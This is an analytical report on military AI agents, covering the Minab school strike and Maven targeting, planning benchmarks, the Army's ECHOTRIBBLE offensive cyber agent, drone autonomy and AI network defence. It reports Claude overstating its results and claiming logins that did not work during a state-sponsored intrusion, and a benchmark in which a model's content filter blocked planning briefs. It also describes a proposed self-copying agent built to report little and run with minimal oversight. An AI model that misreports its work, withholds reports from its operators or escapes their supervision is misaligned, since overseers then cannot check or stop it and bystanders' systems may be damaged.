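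The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall apparently separated it from the compound by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. A US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven, and Maven's recommended targets for the first day included it. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image.

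The officials blame reliance on AI as well as the stale data. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Some people at Central Command also expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting defects in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for reasons to reject a target by rereading the intelligence behind it. A person familiar with the work said the function has already caught some anomalies.

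Before the war, the Pentagon had cut another check, its civilian-harm teams, by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, and the officials couldn't say whether a review would have caught the error.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding on the duty to verify doesn't depend on what any software did.

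Nobody has established that a language model helped choose the school. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting doesn't show that an AI system decided on its own to attack it, and accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry trace the site's selection to an old database entry that a staff without AI could also have used. Such mistakes have happened without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The better-supported charge is that AI left analysts less time to recheck the site, while some of the staff believed that the software was checking it for them.

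Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody checks, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can make the same errors faster. He added that armed forces rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Palantir's later addition supports his point, since it suggests that the same platform could have searched for doubtful targets before the war.

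### Two tests of machine planning

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., October 2026) tested how well language models perform mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out its tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan. The results were unflattering, even though most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning agents.

Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. In one, the United States protects Cuban civilians while preparing, only on paper, for regime change. A competent staff should see that the two must be kept separate, because any hint of regime change would undermine the case for protecting civilians. Each of twenty models received the documents all at once and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another language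 model then marked the briefs against 1,257 yes-or-no requirements. In a trial, its verdicts matched the majority verdict of four trained planners 78% of the time.

The requirements carry different weights: 9 for a point without which the analysis breaks, 5 for an important one and 2 for a useful detail. The experts also listed specific mistakes, which cost 5 or 9. A brief's score is

S = (weight of requirements met − weight of mistakes made) / (weight of all requirements)

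For example, if a scenario has three requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, a brief that meets the 9-point and 2-point requirements but makes a 5-point mistake scores (11 − 5)/16, or about 0.38. A brief that meets all three and makes no mistakes scores 1.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.57 and got 62% of the items right. Grok 4.6 scored 0.54 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.51, but with only ten scenarios, these gaps are too small to rank models with similar scores. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document answers, 49% of those that require combining several facts, and 33% of those that a planner has to infer. They did worst, at 31%, on the questions a commander will need answered before deciding. Letting models reason for longer didn't consistently help.

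At least 60% of the failures were omissions. One brief drew three times on a table that lists seven partner governments, but referred only to "willing regional partners". A commander would see nothing wrong with it, but the staff would not know whose airfields they could plan to use. Each brief also made three to five of the listed mistakes on average. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off all of its briefs on one crisis and four of five on another.

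The MA-Bench result most relevant to Minab concerns the facts a plan takes as given. When models had the chance to make a listed mistake about these facts, they did so 44% of the time. Such mistakes include treating a report as true when the documents mark it as unconfirmed. The Minab record carried no such mark, so these models would have had even less to go on. MA-Bench didn't test Maven, but its results give little reason to trust a language model to notice stale intelligence unless someone has built and tested it for that purpose.

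But MA-Bench tested models answering a single prompt, and an agent could go back to the documents, look up the seven governments and correct its draft. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from Zhengzhou University in China, tested a system that works more like this. One agent proposes routes, another estimates the chance of success and the losses on each, and a third writes timed orders for bombers and fighters. A rule-based checker then looks for impossible moves or missing ammunition and sends faulty plans back for repair.

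Huang and colleagues report that this raised mission success by 19.4% and cut losses and other costs by 41.7% compared with a language model that writes the whole plan in one step. The comparison with named models is easier to interpret. IFPV's plans succeeded in 61% of simulated missions, against 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, from the Chinese firm Alibaba.

All of this happened in a two-dimensional simulator in which bombers attack a target behind layers of air defence. A weapon's chance of hitting follows a simple rule:

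p = p₀(α + β(1 − d/R)), with α + β = 1

Here p₀ is the chance of a hit at point-blank range, d the distance to the target and R the weapon's maximum range. If α is 0.6, a weapon that hits 80% of the time up close hits 48% of the time at the edge of its range. The performance of real air defences also depends on weather, terrain, jamming and crew fatigue.

The success rate also depended heavily on the simulated enemy. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen's plans for the easier missions against different opponents. The plans succeeded 67% of the time when the language model GLM-5 controlled the defenders and 4% of the time against IFPV's own opponent, which had learned to predict where aircraft would fly. A headquarters that tests its plans against a weak simulated enemy could therefore approve plans that a stronger enemy would nearly always defeat.

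### Comparisons with human staffs

Neither test had people do the same work for comparison. A planning team takes a week or more to complete a brief like those in MA-Bench, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used their experts' time on the marking scheme instead. It is therefore unclear how 62% compares with what a human staff would score, which would itself depend on how skilled and how tired they were.

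The most relevant comparison comes from Thunderforge's supplier, Scale AI, and includes control groups, which the other evidence lacks. *Media Monitor* relays that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality, in tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". Outsiders can't assess this result without knowing who ran the tests, how many teams took part or how the testers judged quality. The advertisement for Scale AI's e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, also overstates the result by promising to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36%. Mission analysis is only one stage of planning, so the saving on the whole process would be smaller.

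The US Air Force has compared machines with people in a series of wargames. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in 2025 two suppliers' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battle problems in an hour. It also reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said machines made recommendations 16 times as fast as people. No commander can weigh about 300 solutions per problem, so the systems' value depends on how well they rank them, which the number of solutions doesn't measure.

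Using Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war, according to an article on SoylentNews. The two staffs worked some twenty years apart with different sensors, weapons and communications, so Maven can't account for the whole difference. The comparison also measures output, not accuracy. The same article quotes an admiral as saying that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people had to review that many, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

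None of these figures shows whether a staff catches more or fewer errors when it uses agents. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of officers the same target list with a few out-of-date entries planted in it, letting only one group use an agent, and counting the planted entries each group missed. That count would matter more to people living near the targets than the time saved.

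## Offensive uses: cyber operations and groups of uncrewed weapons

Besides using agents in headquarters to prepare attacks, armed forces want agents that carry them out. Some would be software inside an enemy's computer networks, where they could alter data or disable machines. Others would direct drones and other uncrewed weapons. A drone with one warhead does its damage in one place, and somebody nearby will notice. Software can copy itself, with the same faults in every copy, and the owner of a damaged computer may not find out for weeks who damaged it.

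### Why attackers want to delegate

The simplest reason to use AI agents in cyber operations is scale. A team of ten skilled hackers can work on only a few networks at once, and training more hackers takes years, but running a second copy of an agent takes only computing power. The White House promises in its March 2026 cyber strategy, quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, to adopt agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption".

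Speed matters when a target is available only briefly. A missile launcher may park for ten minutes, and an attacker can use a flaw in a program only until the program's owner fixes it.

Lost communications are a stronger reason to delegate, because closer supervision isn't possible. When jamming cuts the link to a remotely piloted drone, the drone either finishes the attack by itself or fails. A software agent inside a network with no outside connection must work without supervision from the start.

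Advocates also point out that no operator is at risk. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, while sparing pilots and aircrews. But remote control already provides most of this benefit, so the safety argument mainly supports uncrewed weapons rather than agents. Delegation adds protection where drone pilots work close to the front and are targets themselves. It adds little for hackers, who already work at desks away from the fighting.

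Attackers can also tolerate unreliable agents, because a unit that sends ten cheap drones at a tank may need only one to hit. Logistics staffs can tolerate fewer errors, since getting one fuel plan in ten wrong leaves a battalion stranded.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

US Cyber Command, which runs cyber operations for all the services, received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). It is testing commercial models and building systems that let operators switch between models, including foreign ones. The most ambitious plan made public, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, belongs to Army Cyber Command, which handles the Army's share of the work. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes the plan based on documents that the command circulated to potential contractors.

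The Army asked for an agent that finds its own way through computer systems and "neutralizes" targets. In written answers to contractors, it said that neutralizing a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it, and that the programme is "primarily focused" on offence. Help Net Security adds that the agent should work both in cloud systems and on networks cut off from the outside, report back as little as possible, and "operate with minimal human oversight". Operators can set triggers that determine what it attacks and where. In a scenario shown to vendors on 24 June, the agent starts on one laptop, finds other devices on the same network and makes a copy of itself suited to each.

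Under this design, nobody would be in the loop, and probably nobody would be on the loop either, because a supervisor who receives almost no information from an agent has little basis for stopping it. Humans would control the agent mostly through its triggers. Deploying it would resemble laying a sea mine, except that the agent would choose its own route.

The programme is at an early stage, and there is no public evidence of a working tool. The Army invited proposals on 16 July, and Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* reports that the Army cut 65 papers to five around an assessment event on 6–8 October. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, a French item relaying Gizmodo, reports that the Army chose one candidate on 8 October for a future contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, also reports that the Army chose a bid.

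Army Cyber Command didn't respond to Biddle's questions, which included how it would prevent unintended damage. The closest to an official answer came from its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who spoke a week before Biddle's article about the agents the command already has. He said that they help to run, defend and attack networks, and that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). In TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*, he says that the command has not let any agent accept operational risk by itself. Eubank was describing current practice, so neither statement contradicts the plans for ECHOTRIBBLE. He also said that the command gives agents more autonomy as they prove themselves.

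The experts Biddle consulted were alarmed for different reasons. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal and founder of a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called the idea "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already attacked computers that nobody meant them to attack. William Marcellino of RAND compared agents with young soldiers. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that armies trust a 19-year-old corporal with live ammunition partly because the corporal knows enough about the world to think "I probably shouldn't do that". Marcellino doesn't think today's public AI has this knowledge.

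Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, raised the objection that better triggers would do least to address. He accepts that the agent may well hit its target, but asks what it will pass through on the way. An enemy might be running its operation from the computers of an American water utility, and an agent that follows the enemy there could also shut down the water supply. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a blog post that retells Biddle's article, adds Anderson's point that many small businesses, law firms and infrastructure operators have no security specialist. Such an organisation might not understand what had happened to it. The Army could restrict the agent to a list of permitted networks, but that would also keep it from following an enemy who moves, which is much of the reason for wanting an agent.

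### What agents have done inside networks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had misused Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from one stage to the next.

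These percentages limit the multiplier. If people do 10 to 20% of the work, the same people can run at most five to ten times as many operations. But Anthropic also found that Claude overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so people had to check its output. If checking took another 10% of the original effort, people would be doing 20 to 30% of the work, and the maximum would fall to between 3.3 and five times as many operations. All these estimates rest on one company's account of the misuse of its own product, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to verify it.

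The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured what agents can do with no human direction after the initial instruction. It built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

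Three in ten sounds unimpressive until one remembers that an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Repeated attempts against a real network wouldn't be independent, because a defender who noticed the first would make the second harder. The simulated company had no defenders on duty, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute cautioned that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

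Anthropic's case involves real organisations, but people made the main decisions. The agent in the Institute's case worked without people, though it faced no opposition. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent would have to work alone against a military network whose owners are looking for it, and neither case comes close to testing that.

### Four kinds of "AI drone"

News reports often call any group of drones that runs some software an AI swarm. The label covers at least four arrangements, most of which don't involve a language model.

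Among military uses of AI in uncrewed weapons, onboard guidance has the best record in combat. A Ukrainian pilot flies a small drone towards the front, sees a vehicle through its camera and marks it. Software on the drone then tracks the vehicle in the image and steers the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest and the ground may block the radio signal. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance in the final stage raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit that needs about 200 drones to hit 30 vehicles at a 15% hit rate would need only 40 at 75%, a fivefold gain. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and units that get the new equipment first may also have the best pilots. Still, the evidence for this gain is much stronger than for most others in the field. The gain comes from image-tracking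 software that does no planning, and the pilot still selects the target.

A second arrangement lets one operator direct many machines. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported a test in which a single soldier controlled more than 200 drones. A US test involved three. Two American researchers, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, proposed a simple way to work out what such numbers require. Let I be the time an operator spends on one machine at each turn and N the time it can then work unattended. The operator can handle

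(N + I) / I

machines. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention, an operator can handle three when each drone can look after itself for 40 seconds. With 200 drones and only five seconds for each, every drone has to manage alone for more than 16 minutes. So the Chinese soldier can't have been flying 200 drones in the way that a pilot flies one. He presumably gave the group a task, and software divided it up. The number 200 also doesn't show how many would have hit anything.

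In a true swarm, the machines divide the work among themselves. Suppose eight drones are searching a valley and the enemy shoots one down. If a ground computer controls the group, it has to assign the lost drone's area to another. In a swarm, the neighbouring drones detect that it has stopped transmitting and split its area between them. This requires short-range radio and either a set of rules or a trained program, but no language model. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the Ukrainian firm Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones, which worked out among themselves when each should strike. Rickli and Knappe place decentralised swarms more than three years away, presumably because they have larger and more adaptable groups in mind. Whether the 200 Chinese drones were a swarm depends on where the coordinating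 software ran, which can't be determined from a television report.

Language-model agents have a role in the orchestrator, the software that turns a commander's stated intent into tasks for several machines. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit offered $100 million in prizes for an orchestrator that takes orders in plain language. A commander might say, "Watch the north side of the harbour and keep two boats in reserve." The orchestrator then has to work out which boats have enough fuel, divide the water between them and send each a command in its manufacturer's format. The supply officer's fuel agent does similar work with tankers. Bloomberg reported in February that OpenAI's part in one bid was limited to turning spoken orders into digital instructions and did not include operating the drones or choosing targets.

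Operators who give orders in plain language don't have to learn a separate control screen for every machine, but their orders can be misunderstood in ways that a screen would prevent. For example, "Stay off the ferry terminal" could mean that no drone should fly over it or that none should attack it. If the orchestrator picks the wrong meaning, it passes that error to every machine at once.

| Arrangement | What the person settles | What the software settles | Language-model agent? | State |
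|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard guidance | The target | Steering on the final stretch | No | In combat use in Ukraine |
| One operator, many machines | The group's task | Each machine's route and share of the work | Not needed | Tested with three drones in the US and over 200 in China |
| Swarm | The group's task | Coordination, machine to machine | Not needed | Small groups used in Ukraine |
| Orchestrator | The intent, in ordinary words | Which machine does what | Yes | Subject of a US prize competition |

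### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon wants a new organisation to bring such weapons into service faster. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to expand the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the services. He said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command, a type of command that directs operations in a region or of a particular kind. The new command would also have some of the powers of a service such as the Navy, which The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* takes to mean control over people,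 money and purchasing.

In mid-October the command did not yet exist and still needed approval from Congress, although some headlines said that the Pentagon was creating it. A Senate committee had backed the idea as part of the 2027 defence policy bill, but the bill was still pending, and the House would also have to agree. Hegseth's target date is 1 October 2027. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that two weeks after the speech he said each service would set up its own component of the command.

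An interim effort called Project Agincourt is meant to prepare the way. Owen West, who directs the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, will lead it for a year. They are to bring soldiers and engineers together in short development cycles and move spending decisions closer to front-line units. Military Times reports that the project will test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, then expand the ones that work. Combat exposes a drone to jamming by a real enemy, which few test ranges can match, but it also means that soldiers and bystanders may be the first to discover a fault.

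Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" of a few sophisticated weapons and large numbers of cheap ones. That fits Lanchester's square law, which favours larger numbers, but large numbers of cheap drones need either many pilots or software good enough to replace them. A new command can buy drones and train specialists, but reorganisation won't solve the engineering problem of getting the software to manage 16 minutes on its own.

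### What limits the multiplier

Offensive agents are useful only against targets they can reach. If a cyber unit wants to disable 100 enemy networks but has a way into only five, agents that let its staff work on 50 at once won't get it past five unless they also find new ways in. The Pentagon has talked to AI companies about tools that would automatically look for weaknesses in China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks, for use in a conflict, according to Mail.ru's *Пентагон разработает киберинструменты на базе ИИ для выявления уязвимостей в инфраструктуре Китая*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. Access gained this way can disappear before anyone needs it, because owners repair software and replace machines even when they don't know an enemy was relying on them. Drones also have to reach their targets. A better planning agent doesn't make a battery last longer,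 so somebody still has to bring a short-range drone within reach of the front.

Jamming is the strongest argument for autonomy, but drones can also resist it without AI. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that trails back to the pilot, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. The multiplier of five came from comparing guided drones with drones that depend on radio. A comparison with fibre-controlled drones would give a smaller figure, at least at the distances a fibre can cover.

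Jamming is more of a weakness for language-model agents. A capable model needs far more computing power than a small drone can carry, so an orchestrator will usually run on the ground or aboard a larger vehicle and send its orders by radio. If the enemy cuts that link, the drones keep their last instructions and nobody can change them. Similarly, an agent on an isolated network can't use a model in a data centre, so the model has to be deployed with it. The AI Security Institute's results came from some of the most powerful models in existence, while the Army wants something lightweight. Whether ECHOTRIBBLE can work as specified may depend on how much ability a smaller model retains, which is unknown.

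Another limit is the difficulty of telling friend from foe. Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks and have captured many of each other's, and tracking software will follow whichever vehicle the pilot marks. Letting the software choose targets makes the problem worse in places where most vehicles are harmless. In a district with ten military trucks and 190 civilian ones, software that classifies 95% of each correctly would select nine or ten military trucks and nine or ten civilian ones, so about half of its targets would be wrong. Targets are even harder to tell apart in a computer network, because a hospital and a barracks may run the same programs on the same make of computer.

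An agent that finds the right target may still cause damage elsewhere. In 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine. It spread around the world, stopped work at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and caused damage that a White House assessment put at about $10 billion. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, also spread far beyond its target, but it did little harm to other computers because its developers had written it to sabotage only equipment that matched the Iranian plant. Such a strict condition can limit the damage, but Stuxnet's developers knew exactly which machines they wanted to break and spent years preparing. Agents are attractive because they can handle targets that nobody has studied in such detail, which makes the condition much harder to write.

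Copying increases the damage that an error in the triggers can do. If an agent makes three copies of itself and each copy does the same, five rounds produce 364 agents, counting the first, all with the same error. If they stay silent as designed, the operators may first learn of the error from the victims. More frequent contact gives operators a better chance of calling the agents off, but each message also makes the agents easier for the enemy to detect.

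The agent's silence also makes its attack less useful to other forces. The damage from a cyber attack is often temporary, since a technician may restore a disabled radar from a backup within hours. A commander who wants to fly aircraft past that radar needs to know that it is off and will stay off until they have passed. If the agent has erased itself without reporting, the commander has to assume that the radar still works and fire a missile at it anyway.

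## Defensive uses: guarding networks, early warning and interception

Armed forces want AI agents to take over much of the defensive work that technicians do, such as restoring a disabled radar from a backup. They also want machines that watch borders and shoot down drones and missiles, though most of the systems they have for this use older automation.

### What makes a use defensive

A use is defensive in purpose if it is meant to stop or limit an attack. It is defensive in effect if it acts only on the defender's own property or an incoming weapon. An agent that disconnects an infected laptop from its own army's network is defensive in both senses, but some uses are defensive in only one.

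Suppose an agent traces an intrusion to a server abroad and disables it. This has the effect of a cyber attack, even though its purpose is defensive. The server may also belong to a bystander, like the water utility in Hyrum Anderson's example. In its notice for ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army asked for a tool to neutralise "threats or targets", according to Help Net Security. That wording covers both guarding a network and attacking one.

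Striking a missile launcher that appears about to fire is also defensive only in purpose. The strike relies on a prediction that the launcher will fire, whereas an interceptor responds to a missile already in flight. If the crew was only training, the side that meant to defend itself has started the fighting.

A patrol agent can go from defence to attack without any change to its software. When it recognises a truck on a border road and reports the position, the use is defensive if the report goes to guards at the next checkpoint, but offensive if it goes to artillery preparing the way for an advance. Some machines have both roles from the start, such as Ukraine's Toloka underwater drones, which Rickli and Knappe describe as meant for reconnaissance and strikes.

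An action's effect is the better guide to whether an army can safely delegate it, because the effect determines who is harmed by a mistake. If an agent disconnects the wrong laptop on the army's own network, the army is inconvenienced, but disabling the wrong server outside that network harms a third party.

### Finding and repairing flaws

In network defence, agents look for flaws in software, write repairs, sort alerts and isolate machines that an intruder may have entered. They are well suited to finding and repairing flaws because a computer can check much of the result. An agent might notice that a program never checks the length of incoming messages, and send it one that is too long. If the program crashes, the flaw is real. The agent then rewrites the faulty lines, sends the same message again and runs the program's usual tests to see whether the repair broke anything else.

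The best controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concluded in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems to find and repair them. The rules prohibited human involvement, according to Trail of Bits (2025), which came second. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), submitting a repair in 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and repaired 25%.

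These totals combine all seven systems, so they don't show how well an army would do with only one. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and they repaired 11, all in Java programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists no repairs for the six flaws in C, the language used for the core of most operating systems. The presentation also puts the cost at about $152 per successful task, but finding a flaw and repairing it can count as separate tasks.

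Project Glasswing is much larger and less controlled. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. They found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier model. In June, Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations.

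Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic notes that it counted the repairs early, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it probably missed some.

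The backlog remained after almost five months, when Garrity (2026) checked the project's public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of every severity. Its ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, both under 2% of the total. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but he took the numbers from Anthropic's own records. The security writer Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details others would need to judge its claims.

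Finding software flaws has therefore become much easier, while fixing them still takes people's time. An army has an advantage over a volunteer project because it can order its own technicians to install a fix. But it also owns old equipment whose software is hard to fix because few people still understand it.

The US Army discussed that problem with 14 executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI at a Pentagon exercise on agents in cyber defence on 27 April 2026. In the scenario, set in a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously, changing its methods faster than human defenders could respond. The participants looked for existing tools that could help and for ways to work around the Army's mixture of old and new systems. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026)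 says the Army wants to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days. The event was a half-day discussion, so it can't show how well an agent defends a network.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Sorting alerts is harder to automate than repairing code, because no quick test proves that a strange login is an intruder. The rarity of real attacks makes it harder still. Take a network that records a million events a day, ten of them real threats. A detector catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events:

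true alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of events correctly. At five minutes per alarm, analysts would need 84 hours to review the day's alarms, or ten or eleven full shifts. To bring false alarms down to the number of real ones, the detector would have to flag only one harmless event in 100,000.

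An agent can help by investigating alarms as an analyst would. If a soldier's account logs in from another country at three in the morning, the agent could check whether the soldier is travelling, whether the soldier normally uses that laptop and what the account did next. If these checks dismissed 99% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, people would receive about 20 alarms a day, roughly half of them real. This works only if the checks use evidence the detector didn't have, because an agent that rereads the same log entry will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes.

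If an agent responds directly to the detector's alarms, nobody has to spend 84 hours reading them, but the agent disconnects about 1,000 harmless machines a day. At 15 minutes each, users lose 250 hours of machine time. An office might accept this to stop ten intrusions, but an air-defence headquarters might lose its radar picture during a raid. An enemy could also trigger disconnections deliberately by making harmless machines look infected.

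An army can limit the harm by requiring stronger evidence for more disruptive actions. For example, an agent might ask for a second password after any alarm, since a mistaken request does little harm and is easy to undo. It might cut off a machine only when several signs agree, and never if the machine is on a protected list.

The US Army hasn't settled which of these actions to delegate. Its monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, according to Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Without a false-alarm rate, it is hard to judge from that figure whether an agent could safely act on the platform's alerts. A companion effort, Project Griffin, is meant to supply agents that respond without waiting for an operator. The Army received 108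 proposals and planned to choose two companies in mid-October. Pugh also described plans for decoys that would lure an enemy's agents away from important systems and make them waste computing power.

General Eubank said that none of Army Cyber Command's agents had yet strayed, and he credited the tight limits on what they may do. He expects the main question to be whether people are ready to let agents act.

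Brian Hermann, who manages cyber programmes at the Pentagon's network agency, wants to automate 75 to 80% of a defender's routine work. In MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80%*, he proposes that people first approve each response rule an AI system writes, and later let some rules take effect immediately. He said the Pentagon wasn't ready to let AI make independent decisions at scale, partly because an enemy might corrupt the AI and turn its responses against the network. More connections also increase the risk. Roughly 600 organisations use the US intelligence agencies' top-secret network, and an intelligence official quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026) warned that one system's actions could spread across all of it.

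### Warning sensors, base protection and interceptors

Outside computer networks, most automated defence doesn't use language-model agents. Rickli and Knappe mention sentry towers that Anduril is testing, which detect possible intruders and can launch a drone. The US Navy's Task Force 59 has tested and used uncrewed early-warning craft in the Persian Gulf since at least 2023. On US bases, interceptor drones have responded much faster than manually controlled systems. All these systems can do their jobs with image recognition, radar tracking and preset rules.

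An agent could still be useful between the alarm and the response. When a tower detects movement, the agent could check whether a patrol is due, turn a second camera towards the spot and ask the guards what they see. Conventional software can do this too if its developers anticipated the situation. A language model might also handle situations they didn't anticipate, such as a villager phoning to say that sheep have got through the fence.

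Interception leaves less time for such reasoning. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in 48 seconds. An agent might use ten of those seconds to compare sensor readings and choose an interceptor. But steering the interceptor requires corrections many times a second, which simpler guidance software does better. The agent would direct this older automation, as the orchestrator does in an attack.

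### Is defence the safer place to delegate?

There are three arguments for delegating defence to AI agents before delegating attack. Incoming missiles and fast cyber attacks leave little time for a person to decide. The defender knows the ground or network it is guarding, while an attacker's agent must enter unfamiliar territory. The defender's target is usually a missile, a drone or a piece of malware, so destroying it kills nobody.

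The Patriot air-defence system met all three conditions on paper when US forces took it to Iraq in 2003. Patriot isn't a language-model agent, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Defense Science Board (2005), the report of a Pentagon advisory panel, judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of the missiles caused damage. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

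Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two wrong engagements amount to one per 20,500 missions, a rate about twenty times lower than the imagined network detector's, but they made up 18% of all eleven engagements. The comparison is rough, because many aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. The panel thought Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

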